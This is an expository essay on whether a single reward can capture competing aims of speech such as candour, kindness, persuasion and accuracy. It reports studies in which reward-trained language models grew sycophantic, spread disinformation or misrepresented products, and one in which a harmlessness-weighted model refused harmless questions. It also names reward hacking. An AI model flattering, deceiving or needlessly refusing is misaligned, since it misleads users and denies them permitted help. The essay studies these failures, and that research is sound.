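Ordinary conversation violates the fifth axiom more often than any other. Suppose the man makes two remarks to his colleague, each either frank or exaggerated. A frank remark gains him 1 unit of support and an exaggerated one gains him 3. She half forgives the first exaggeration, so he loses 1 unit of trust, but a second one looks like a habit and he loses another 6.

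| First remark | Second remark | Total worth |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Frank | 2 |
| Frank | Exaggerated | 3 |
| Exaggerated | Frank | 3 |
| Exaggerated | Exaggerated | −1 |

The speaker does better to exaggerate after a frank remark and to be frank after an exaggeration. Which continuation is better therefore depends on the first remark, and this violates the fifth axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call *memorylessness*. It requires that someone comparing what might happen next be able to ignore how he got there. A Markov reward would have to be both higher and lower for exaggeration than for frankness.

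As with the product of persuasion and trust, a reward that depends on history solves the problem. The reward for each remark is the amount by which it changes the utility of the conversation so far. Here the reward for exaggerating is 2 after a frank remark and −3 after an exaggerated one, and the reward for a frank remark is 1 in either case. Bowling and colleagues point out that this method works for any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, so trust alone is no reason to abandon a single reward.

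The cost is memory. In general, whoever computes the reward must remember everything that was said, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to do so. If there are ten possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns can go in 10²⁰ ways. As *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) notes, such a reward also raises the question of whether the agent's own description of its situation must grow to match. (Two of that paper's authors, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, also wrote *Reward is Enough*.)

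Often a summary of the history is enough. The man needs only a record of whether he has already exaggerated. Adding that fact to the state, which is the information the agent has about its situation, makes the reward Markov again. Real trust depends on more, such as which claims she has checked, what her friends have told her and whether he apologised. Twenty such yes-or-no facts give about a million possible states. He also can't observe her trust directly, so he has to infer it from her behaviour. A language model reads the conversation so far before each reply, but it can use what someone said in a conversation last month only if that was stored.

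History can matter when aims are combined, even if it doesn't matter to any of them alone. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with an example about work and play, and the same numbers can describe a guest who visits his friend every week. Flattery gives 0.5 of pleasure, and pleasure a week later counts half as much. Candour gives 0.3 of trust, and trust a week later counts 0.9 times as much.

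| Plan | Total value as seen today |
|---|---|
| Flatter every week | 1.00 |
| Be candid every week | 3.00 |
| Flatter once, then be candid | 3.20 |
| Flatter twice, then be candid | 3.18 |

The best plan is to flatter her tonight and start being candid next week. But next week the table is the same, so he flatters her again. He keeps postponing candour and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

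Pitis proves that this problem is general. The proof assumes that preferences under each aim, and under all the aims combined, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It also assumes that the speaker doesn't change his plans just because time has passed, and that he is indifferent between two options whenever they are equally good by every aim. Every aim must have some influence, and the method of combining them must work for any set of aims. No Markov reward built from the aims meets all these requirements if future rewards can be discounted at different rates for different aims, but a weighted sum does if the rates are the same.

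The solution is to multiply each aim's weight by its own discount after every step. After one evening of flattery, pleasure has a weight of 0.5 and trust has a weight of 0.9. Being candid from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while flattering once more first is worth 2.68, so the guest keeps to his plan. This requires storing one extra number per aim, which is far less than a record of every conversation. The drawback is that his priorities on the first evening determine his priorities on all later evenings. After ten visits, the weight on pleasure relative to trust has fallen to about 0.3% of what it was. Pitis considers this a strong argument against requiring consistency over long periods, and proposes letting the influence of old priorities fade.

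### What the impossibility results assume

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a broader result about rules that rank policies by their expected total on each of several rewards. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. This excludes every rule in this table, apart from degenerate cases.

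| Rule | Example in speech |
|---|---|
| Put one aim strictly first | Be as honest as possible, and let persuasion break ties |
| Raise the lowest total | Improve whichever of informing and kindness is doing worse |
| Count the targets met | Be honest enough, kind enough and persuasive enough, or as many of these as possible |
| Maximise one aim above a floor on another | Persuade as much as possible while honesty averages at least 0 |

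The result is strong partly because Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They argue that this is the right test because training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward needs to guide the agent among imperfect ones. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy uses no randomness or memory, a suitable Markov reward always exists. It gives 0 for the remark the policy prescribes in each situation and −1 for anything else. But the designer could write down that reward only if she already knew the right thing to say in every situation.

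Their rules also apply to averages over many conversations, as with the charity that emails a million strangers, and not to each conversation separately. They use the same discount for every aim and keep the states fixed, so the agent can't add a record of past exaggerations to the state.

That last assumption matters for trust, but not for the rule about average honesty. No amount of memory helps with that rule, because it compares what the man says in one conversation with what he would have said if the coin had landed the other way. Memory can therefore fix violations of the fifth axiom, but not of independence or continuity.

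Skalse and Abate's other two results concern problems that can be repaired. The first is about caution. A speaker might prefer a reliable gain of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, because he doesn't want to risk a friendship on one bold remark. They show that if this caution is expressed by transforming the agent's total reward, and the discount is at least 0.5, no Markov reward matches the transformed total in every environment. The second is about instructions that depend on what remains possible, such as "never say anything you couldn't take back". A suitable reward exists for any one known listener, but the designer would have to list everything that listener would never forget, and make a new list for each new listener.

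*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop version, claimed to disprove Sutton's hypothesis. The later paper makes the more modest claim that there are things Markov rewards can't express. This is fairer, since Sutton's wording doesn't require the reward to be Markov. But it does require the agent to maximise an expected value, so the rules about average honesty and strict priority remain counterexamples even if the reward may depend on history.

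Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks what a vector reward adds. The task is only to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, and a policy is acceptable if its total on each reward reaches a minimum. Suppose the man meets his colleague alternately on Mondays and Thursdays, without end. He may pitch on Mondays and discuss risks on Thursdays, or the reverse, but he may not do the same thing every time. If a single Markov reward makes both acceptable patterns best, then pitching and discussing risks must be equally good on each day, so pitching every time is also best.

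Two rewards solve this. With Miura's figures, each pitch earns +1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, with a discount of 0.9 per meeting. The minimum totals are 2 and −8, so the discounted amount of pitching must lie between 2 and 8. Pitching every time gives 10, never pitching gives 0, and the two acceptable patterns give about 5.3 and 4.7. Miura proves that such thresholds can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones if none of the policies involves chance and no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. This may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

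However, if the man tosses a coin at every meeting, his total is 5 and he passes, although he will often pitch several times in a row. No choice of thresholds can reject him while accepting both patterns, because his average behaviour is exactly halfway between them. Remembering the last meeting helps the agent more here than receiving a second number, because a single reward can then give the man 1 whenever he does the opposite of what he did last time. Under that reward, both patterns get full marks, constant pitching gets nothing and tossing a coin gets half.

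### Whether breaking an axiom is a mistake

Psychologists, most famously Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have documented many ways people depart from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from how they behave in pursuing it, so the guest may blurt out different things from week to week and still have a goal that fits on one scale. This is a fair point about behaviour, but it assumes that people's goals satisfy the axioms, which is what a critic doubts.

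Whether it is irrational to break an axiom depends on the axiom. A letter writer who prefers his second draft to his first, his third to his second and his first to his third will never settle on a draft to post, and hardly anyone would defend his preferences as a goal. A speaker who cares whether he has already lied to somebody breaks the fifth axiom, but he isn't irrational, because that axiom only describes what a simple reward can represent. Leaving candour and kindness unranked isn't inconsistent either, though his preferences may then not settle what he should say.

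The main disagreement is over independence. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice in each. Some people change their minds when they see this. Others say they valued the certainty. Abel and colleagues treat such sensitivity to risk as a goal that the axiom excludes.

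The objection to the man with the average-honesty rule is that he can end up abandoning his own plans. He decides to toss a coin between exaggerating and volunteering a weakness, and the toss comes out in favor of exaggerating. If he applies his rule to this conversation alone, he will send the plain pitch instead. If he does so every time, he ends up with a mix of plain pitches and volunteered weaknesses, which he ranked below the original coin toss. He can avoid this by sticking to his plan, and a designer can build an agent that does the same. The rule was about his conduct as a whole, so it seems odd to fault him because it gives a different answer for a single conversation.

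A designer who accepts such goals must still find a way to train for them. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for lexicographic and constrained aims. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways to specify an agent's objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They suspect the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general. A Markov reward with a large penalty for lying may therefore be a sensible choice, even for a designer who thinks lying is forbidden outright.

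*Three Dogmas* advises designers to learn what the five axioms exclude before they write a reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that even the link between reward and preference involves a choice. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if it always leads to better histories from some point on. On that definition, a speaker who causes years of hurt before doing lasting good may rank above one who was kind throughout. Another definition could rank them differently, and the same reward would then represent a different goal.

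Even when a speaker's preferences satisfy all five axioms, the theorem only turns them into numbers. A designer can't use it to find out how much hurt should outweigh a falsehood, because she has to decide that before she can calculate the reward.

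## Who sets the weights, and whether they can be fixed in advance

A designer who decides how heavily to weigh hurt against falsehood may get the balance right for one listener on one occasion. The guest's friend may want comfort on the evening of her party and a frank verdict a week later, when she is choosing a recipe for the wedding. Her sister may want the frank verdict every time. A designer who fixes the weights before the agent meets either of them has to choose whose balance to use.

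### British and American listeners

Cultures may also weigh candour and kindness differently, but this is hard to tell from how people talk. A British speaker who calls a film "quite boring" may be softening the verdict to be polite, or "quite" may be a weaker word in Britain. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* reports three experiments designed to separate these explanations.

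In the first, 49 people from the two countries read short dialogues and judged, for example, how helpful Amy found her friend's baking tips if she called them "very helpful". British participants took "very" to be stronger than Americans did. They took "quite" to be weaker, but only with negative words such as "boring". The two groups did not differ reliably on "slightly", "kind of" or "extremely".

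If politeness explained the gap between the two countries, the gap should shrink when the words aren't addressed to anyone. The researchers therefore gave 39 people the same scenes with a narrator describing the tips. The difference over "very" disappeared, but the difference over "quite" remained. Another 40 people rated how polite each remark was, and their ratings helped predict how people interpreted the words. But differences between the countries' ratings did not explain the differences in interpretation.

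The researchers then fitted a Rational Speech Act model in which speakers weigh being informative, kind and brief. They let different parts of the model vary between the countries and compared the resulting prediction errors.

| What may differ between the countries | Error (log loss, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11,250 |
| Weight on kindness | 11,250 |
| Penalty for extra words | 11,248 |
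| Weight on informing | 11,244 |
| Weight on informing and penalty for extra words | 11,236 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 11,226 |
| Meanings of all the words | 11,219 |
| Everything | 11,194 |

Differences in the weights on informing and brevity explained part of the gap. Letting the weight on kindness differ brought no improvement. Differences in the meaning of "quite" mattered more than all the weights the researchers tried, and the model that varied only that meaning did best on the stricter of their two tests for unnecessary complexity.

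This doesn't prove that the British and Americans care equally about feelings, because the experiments measured how people understand remarks, not how they choose them. The researchers also suspect that their politeness ratings measured kindness poorly. Still, anyone who infers weights from speech can get them wrong by misunderstanding the words. A designer who gave "quite boring" its American meaning, for example, would conclude that British speakers are blunter than they are.

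The researchers also point out that a single weight for each country averages over regions and classes with different customs. The same problem arises whenever a designer trains one reward on many people's judgments.

### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose an agent can give a frank, hedged or flattering reply. Half its listeners like frankness and half like flattery, and they rate each reply from 0 to 10.

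| | Frank | Hedged | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the listeners | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| The other half | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Average rating | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Share of comparisons won | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An agent that maximises the average rating gives everyone the hedged reply, which every listener rates a 6, so nobody gets the reply they like best.

Developers more often ask people which of two replies is better. If each listener always picks the reply they would rate higher, every comparison in the table splits evenly. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which says that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability

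1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is a reply's score. An even split means that the two scores are equal, so the reward model ties all three replies, and the agent has no reason to choose even the compromise. Each comparison recorded which reply a listener preferred but not by how much, so the pooled data no longer show that both groups find the hedged reply tolerable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) used the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's preferences but is missing from the data, such as who is judging, by what standard and in what situation. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains, they found that the usual training method combines the hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect scores each reply by its average share of wins against the other replies. According to their theorem, as restated in *Implicit Safety Alignment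 from Crowd Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on unlimited data scores one reply above another if and only if the first has the higher Borda count.

A small change in the audience can have a large effect under this rule. Suppose 55% of listeners like frankness. The frank reply now wins 55% of its comparisons, the hedged one 50% and the flattering one 45%, so everyone gets the frank reply. But its average rating is only 5.5, while the hedged reply still averages 6. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites Gölz and colleagues, who showed more generally that training on comparisons can fail to maximise average utility when users differ.

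The outcome also depends on which replies the data include. Suppose the data gain a clumsier version of the hedged reply, which every listener ranks just below the original. Because the original always beats it, the original's share of wins rises from 50% to 67%, while the frank reply's stays at 55%. Everyone now gets the hedged reply, even though listeners' preferences haven't changed and 55% of them prefer the frank one.

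*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says the Borda count favours replies that many people find acceptable over those that some people strongly support. It adds that real reward models only approximate this rule, because they learn from few comparisons and must generalise to new replies.

A designer could use a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) tests training methods that imitate the Copeland and Kemeny rules, which rank replies by the results of head-to-head votes. Copeland's rule would pick the frank reply in the last example, since a majority prefers it to each of the others. But 45% of listeners would still get the reply they like least, and no voting rule can please both groups if everyone gets the same reply.

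Disagreement may matter less if people are easy to satisfy. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) covers 107 prompts, each with three raters. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two raters accepted more than one reply. A designer would often have several widely acceptable replies to choose from, though the third rater may have rejected any of them.

### A reward that depends on the listener

A defender of the single reward can answer that the designer should have scored each combination of reply and listener, rather than each reply alone. The frank reply would then score 10 with a listener who likes frankness and 0 with one who likes flattery. The agent would still receive only one number for each reply, but if it knows whom it is talking to, it can give each listener their favourite, which raises the average rating from 6 to 10.

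The agent lacked information about its listeners, which a second score wouldn't have provided. Even with separate scores for informing and sparing feelings, it would have to say the same thing to everyone if it couldn't tell its listeners apart.

A single reward can even give the agent a reason to seek that information. Let p be the probability that a listener likes frankness. The frank reply has an expected rating of 10p, the flattering one 10(1 − p), and the hedged one 6. The agent should be frank if p is above 0.6, flatter if it is below 0.4, and hedge in between. If p is 0.5, asking the listener what she wants would raise the expected rating from 6 to 10, so the agent should ask unless annoyance at the question would lower her rating by more than 4 points.

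When the agent can't ask, it has to infer what the listener wants. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgments about distributing humanitarian aid, learns several sets of weights and uses observed facts about the context to decide how much each set counts. The paper also lists other remedies, such as reward models that infer the hidden context. Such inferences need data about each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* points out that a platform may collect many comparisons overall but few repeated ones from any single user, and that one user's choices may reveal little about another's.

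Even a perfect record of the listener's ratings doesn't settle whether she should set the weights. The friend may give flattery a 10 tonight and regret that rating at the wedding, and the guests who will eat the cake never rated the reply.

### Weights that arrive with the request

The defender's answer assumes that the agent has learned how to speak to each kind of listener. But a firm may decide how much it values brevity only after it buys a model, and a user may want blunt criticism today and encouragement tomorrow. Separate scores help here because the designer can recalculate the total for any weights.

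The most direct way to use such scores is to train a separate language model for each set of weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this in *Which Preferences to Train On?* for eleven balances of harmlessness and helpfulness, which took about 102 hours on a graphics processor. A method called Rewarded Soups needs less computing. It trains one model for each aim and averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weights.

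Averaging two models' parameters doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained models at several balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, then blended neighbouring models to reach the balances in between. The blends' scores differed from those of models trained directly at the new balance by 1.14 points on average, compared with 1.69 for the nearest existing model. But at a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the blend's helpfulness score was far from the directly trained model's.

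Lee and colleagues instead trained one model, MAESTRO, to take the weights from its prompt. A prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, separate reward models score each reply on each aim, and the system combines the scores using those weights. The same reply can therefore earn a high reward under one prompt and a low one under another, so the model learns to adapt its replies to the weights.

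The designer still has to decide which weights to train the model on. Training mostly on nearly equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness, where the model also needed to train on extreme weights. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

Training MAESTRO took about 9 hours, less than a tenth of the time for the eleven separate models, and the results were as good or better. On one set of harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, MAESTRO's lowest total score across the different weightings was 0.76, against 0.41 for the best of four less computationally demanding methods. When a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the model with all the weight on helpfulness listed some. With equal weights, it also told the user to check local laws and get a licence, and with all the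 weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

A model trained only on harmlessness and helpfulness also responded to requests for humour and helpfulness. Its replies covered four to five times the range of the original model's replies to the same prompts. The objection that separate rewards help only with aims someone listed is therefore a little weaker for language models, because they have already learned what "humour" means. The test was fairly easy, though, since both pairs included helpfulness.

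MAESTRO partly supports both sides of the dispute. The total reward for a reply is a single number that depends on the weights in the prompt, much as the defender's reward depends on the listener. But the designer could calculate that number for any weights only because she had a separate score for each aim, and the system also keeps a separate prediction for each aim while it trains. MAESTRO also has the limits of weighted sums. If the three messages about the man's plan were the only options, no percentages in the prompt would make the tactful one best.

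Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and applies the weights while it writes, so changing them requires no training. In *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposes seven ways to continue a reply, and three scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The system combines the ratings using the current weights, compares the candidates in pairs and usually picks one that does well.

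Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If one scorer's ratings vary widely and another's hardly vary, the first will determine most choices. Karmakar and colleagues calculated that, with equal weights and no correction, harmlessness would have 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%. Their system therefore rescales each scorer's ratings to the same spread. When they turned off the rescaling, the honesty of the replies fell from 0.66 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models of polite speech had the same difficulty because their unit of kindness was arbitrary.

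Even with the correction, changing Swiss-Knife's weights had little effect. The correlation between the weight on an aim and the score for it was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant, and putting all the weight on honesty produced less honest replies than two of the mixed settings did. Karmakar and colleagues tested only seven settings, so testing more might show a clearer effect. Swiss-Knife's replies scored better overall than the unmodified model's (0.797 against 0.750, as judged by another language model), but it wrote them about eleven times more slowly.

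If users don't know what weights to ask for, a program could choose them. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose weights for each prompt, while a language model learned to write replies that fit them. This method mostly achieved better trade-offs between aims than rival methods. Weights calculated directly from the reward models' scores worked worse in training than random ones, so the learned weights were useful in training.

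Xu and colleagues train the network partly to produce weights that the language model can easily follow, and partly to match the scores of the replies the language model already writes. Neither objective gives the network information about whether the person asking wants comfort or criticism, so the weights it learns to produce aren't necessarily right for a listener. When Xu and colleagues tested the finished model, they set the weights themselves.

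### Which aims need adjustable weights

Adjustable weights are useful only if the best reply depends on the aim. To measure this, Tsoi and Dönmez took pairs of replies that people had rated on several qualities and counted how often the more helpful reply was worse on a second quality. They then trained models at several settings of the weights and checked whether both qualities improved.

| Quality paired with helpfulness | Pairs of replies in conflict | Weights at which both improved |
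|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3% | All |
| Coherence | 7% | All |
| Complexity | 20% | Two of five |
| Greater length | 23% | One |
| Concision | 77% | None |

The weights need adjusting for concision, because low weights on helpfulness gave shorter replies and high weights gave more helpful ones. Correctness and coherence need no such adjustment, because one model can improve each of them along with helpfulness.

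The prediction failed on a second dataset, which GPT-4 had rated. Honesty, truthfulness and following instructions conflicted with helpfulness in only 16% to 19% of pairs, yet every trained model got worse on the quality paired with helpfulness. Many of the models had begun to ramble, with replies of up to about 970 words full of repeated phrases. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited the repetition, the scores for both qualities rose. At least part of the apparent conflict between honesty and helpfulness therefore came from how the models wrote, though measuring how much would require an independent judge. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained only one model at each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

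Lee and colleagues found much stronger conflicts. Their reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked two replies the same way only 26% of the time, while unrelated scorers would do so about half the time. For humour and helpfulness, the figure was 36% to 38%. For summaries, it was 44% between quality and faithfulness to the original, which left little to adjust.

Some of the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness may come from the reward models rather than from the aims themselves. On one dataset, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model for harmlessness gave high scores to refusals. A better reward model would have removed that conflict without a change in the weights.

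None of these studies measured candour against kindness, or persuasion against trust, and an average conflict rate could be misleading for such pairs. Suppose one cake in twenty is bad, and candour and kindness call for different replies only then. The guest's weights would matter only for the bad cakes. A designer who saw that the two aims conflict 5% of the time, less often than helpfulness and coherence, might overlook this and conclude that she could fix the weights in advance.

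When the aims conflict, someone has to decide who may change the weights. In Lee and colleagues' example prompt, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the agent is instructed to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful. If the user could write that instruction, he could reverse the numbers. Tsoi and Dönmez warn of the same danger and would let the people affected choose which trade-offs to offer. A firm might reasonably let each listener choose how gently the agent criticises a cake while not letting users change the weight on harmlessness. It would need a reason for each weight it fixed in advance and each it left open.

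## What training on one number does to language models

A firm that trains a sales assistant only to sell gives accuracy a weight of zero, whether or not it means to. Several groups of researchers have trained or steered language models towards one aim of speech and then measured how well they met another. OpenAI has described what went wrong in 2025 when it changed the mix of rewards used to train the model behind ChatGPT.

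### How a score changes what a model says

Developers start with a language model that already writes fluent replies, known as the reference model. The model writes replies to many prompts, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. As Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, explains, the aim is to maximise the average of

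r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here r(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the new model's probability of giving that reply, and π₀(y | x) is the reference model's. The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the reference model, and a larger β makes the penalty stronger. The penalty limits *reward hacking*, in which a model finds replies that score well without being good.

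The best model by this standard gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Suppose the reference model calls a bad cake "dreadful" 20% of the time, "a little dry" 60% and "delicious" 20%. Suppose also that the reward is only the score for sparing feelings, which was 0, 7 and 10 for these replies in the first table.

| β | "Dreadful" | "A little dry" | "Delicious" | Average for feelings | Average for informing |
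|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 20% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 62% | 28% | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 40% | 60% | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.004% | 13% | 87% | 9.6 | 0.8 |

The model informs less because the replies that spare feelings most are also the least informative, even though nothing in this reward counts against informing. As the penalty weakens, each point gained for feelings comes with a larger loss of informing, from about 0.9 points at first to about 2 at the end. If the cake had been good, "delicious" would have been both kind and true, and the same training would have improved both scores. Training on a single score therefore erodes an aim the score omits only if, among the replies the model might give, those with higher scores serve that aim less.

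Song notes that training also tends to concentrate a model on a narrow set of preferred replies, making its output less diverse and creative, and that some researchers now reward novelty as well. A score for what people prefer can thus fail to measure expression as well as truth.

### Sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to pursue the goals of Silver and colleagues' salesperson and politician, and to gain engagement on social media. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters. A model read a real product description, candidate's biography or news story and wrote two competing messages about it. GPT-4o mini then played twenty people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose between them.

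El and Zou trained each model to imitate the messages that most of its audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict each audience member's thoughts. They told the models to stay truthful. After training, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items in each task for false statements and other problems. In the table, extra wins are the percentage points by which a trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%.

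| Model | Sales: extra wins | Misrepresented products | Elections: extra wins | Disinformation | Social media: extra wins | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.9% | – | 5.7% | – | 1.7% |
| Qwen, winning messages | 0.1 | 1.4% | 2.4 | 7.0% | 5.4 | 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 1.3% | 3.0 | 7.2% | 7.5 | 4.8% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.3% | – | 5.1% | – | 7.8% |
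| Llama, winning messages | 6.3 | 2.4% | 4.2 | 6.4% | 2.8 | 6.6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.6% | 4.9 | 6.4% | 2.4 | 5.5% |

False statements in election messages rose by 22% to 27% in all four trained models. The results on the other tasks are less clear. On social media, text feedback nearly tripled Qwen's disinformation, but Llama gained engagement while making fewer false statements. In the sales task, Qwen misrepresented about 15 products in 1,024, up from 9, but its sales hardly rose.

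The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from versions of Llama that were trained differently. The version with the larger sales gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before training, a difference within the variation between repeated checks.

Changing the audience also changed the results. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the models still won more often. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 88 of 100 messages. This supports the labels for common problems, but 20 messages per problem are too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent, which would be larger than the increase in Qwen's misrepresentation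 from 0.9% to 1.4%.

One of the false statements was very small. A news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post said 80. The simulated audience saw only the posts, so it could not have caught the error. As in the earlier model of trust, honesty has no advantage when the listener never finds out about a lie, so defenders of the single reward would expect such carelessness. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications, because they know things the messages don't tell them. El and Zou tested one model on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. However, these people chose between descriptions and never used the products.

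Text feedback includes twenty people's reasons, so it gives the model much more information than one number. El and Zou found that, on average, it affected harmful behaviour about as much as imitating the winners did. Richer feedback did not protect accuracy when all of it came from people who couldn't judge accuracy.

### Warmth and accuracy

A doctor can be kind and still give the right diagnosis. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether language models can also combine warmth with truth. They took 1,617 real chatbot conversations, made the chatbots' replies warmer without changing their content, and trained five models, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies.

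The warm models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages. The gap between warm and original models widened from about 7 points to 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. So a warm model is least reliable in situations like the guest's, where a disappointed friend hopes to hear that her cake was good.

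Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. They trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Most of the warm models did as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them, also made them less accurate, though less consistently.

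These models learned by imitation, without any reward, from replies whose content was meant to be the same as before. One plausible explanation is that a model learns from human writing that warm people soften hard truths, and picks up that habit along with the tone. If so, a designer would have to check accuracy even after a change that seemed to affect only style.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to optimizing language models for a single score. In three studies, 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

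Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model proposed at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The language model stayed the same, so the reward model affected only which of its replies were sent.

With two Llama models, choosing replies by score shifted people's opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations made their claims more accurate, by 4.9 points, but not reliably more persuasive. With more advanced models, choosing replies by score added less than one point of persuasion on average.

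Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the most effective tactics produced more errors. The best of eight tactics was to supply many facts. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o did this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong, and it may run out of good evidence.

False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to make things up, which raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points without making it more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims in a conversation, they found no evidence that more false claims meant more persuasion. If the errors are only a by-product, a designer could include accuracy in the score and lose little persuasion. The conflict between accuracy and persuasion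 would then come mostly from leaving accuracy out of the score, rather than from the aims themselves.

The trade-off matters more as models become more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. Models newer than those in the 2025 experiments may trade accuracy for persuasion at a different rate.

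Ordinary product development can have larger effects than training aimed at persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training in ways outsiders couldn't see, though it disclosed more about the next version.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company published two accounts of what happened, which differ in emphasis.

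The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to the company having "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked a reply when they read it, much as the friend might rate "delicious" highly on the evening of her party. OpenAI proposed to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and promised them more control.

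The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company combines several reward signals. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The company says that the signals it chooses and the weights it gives them shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

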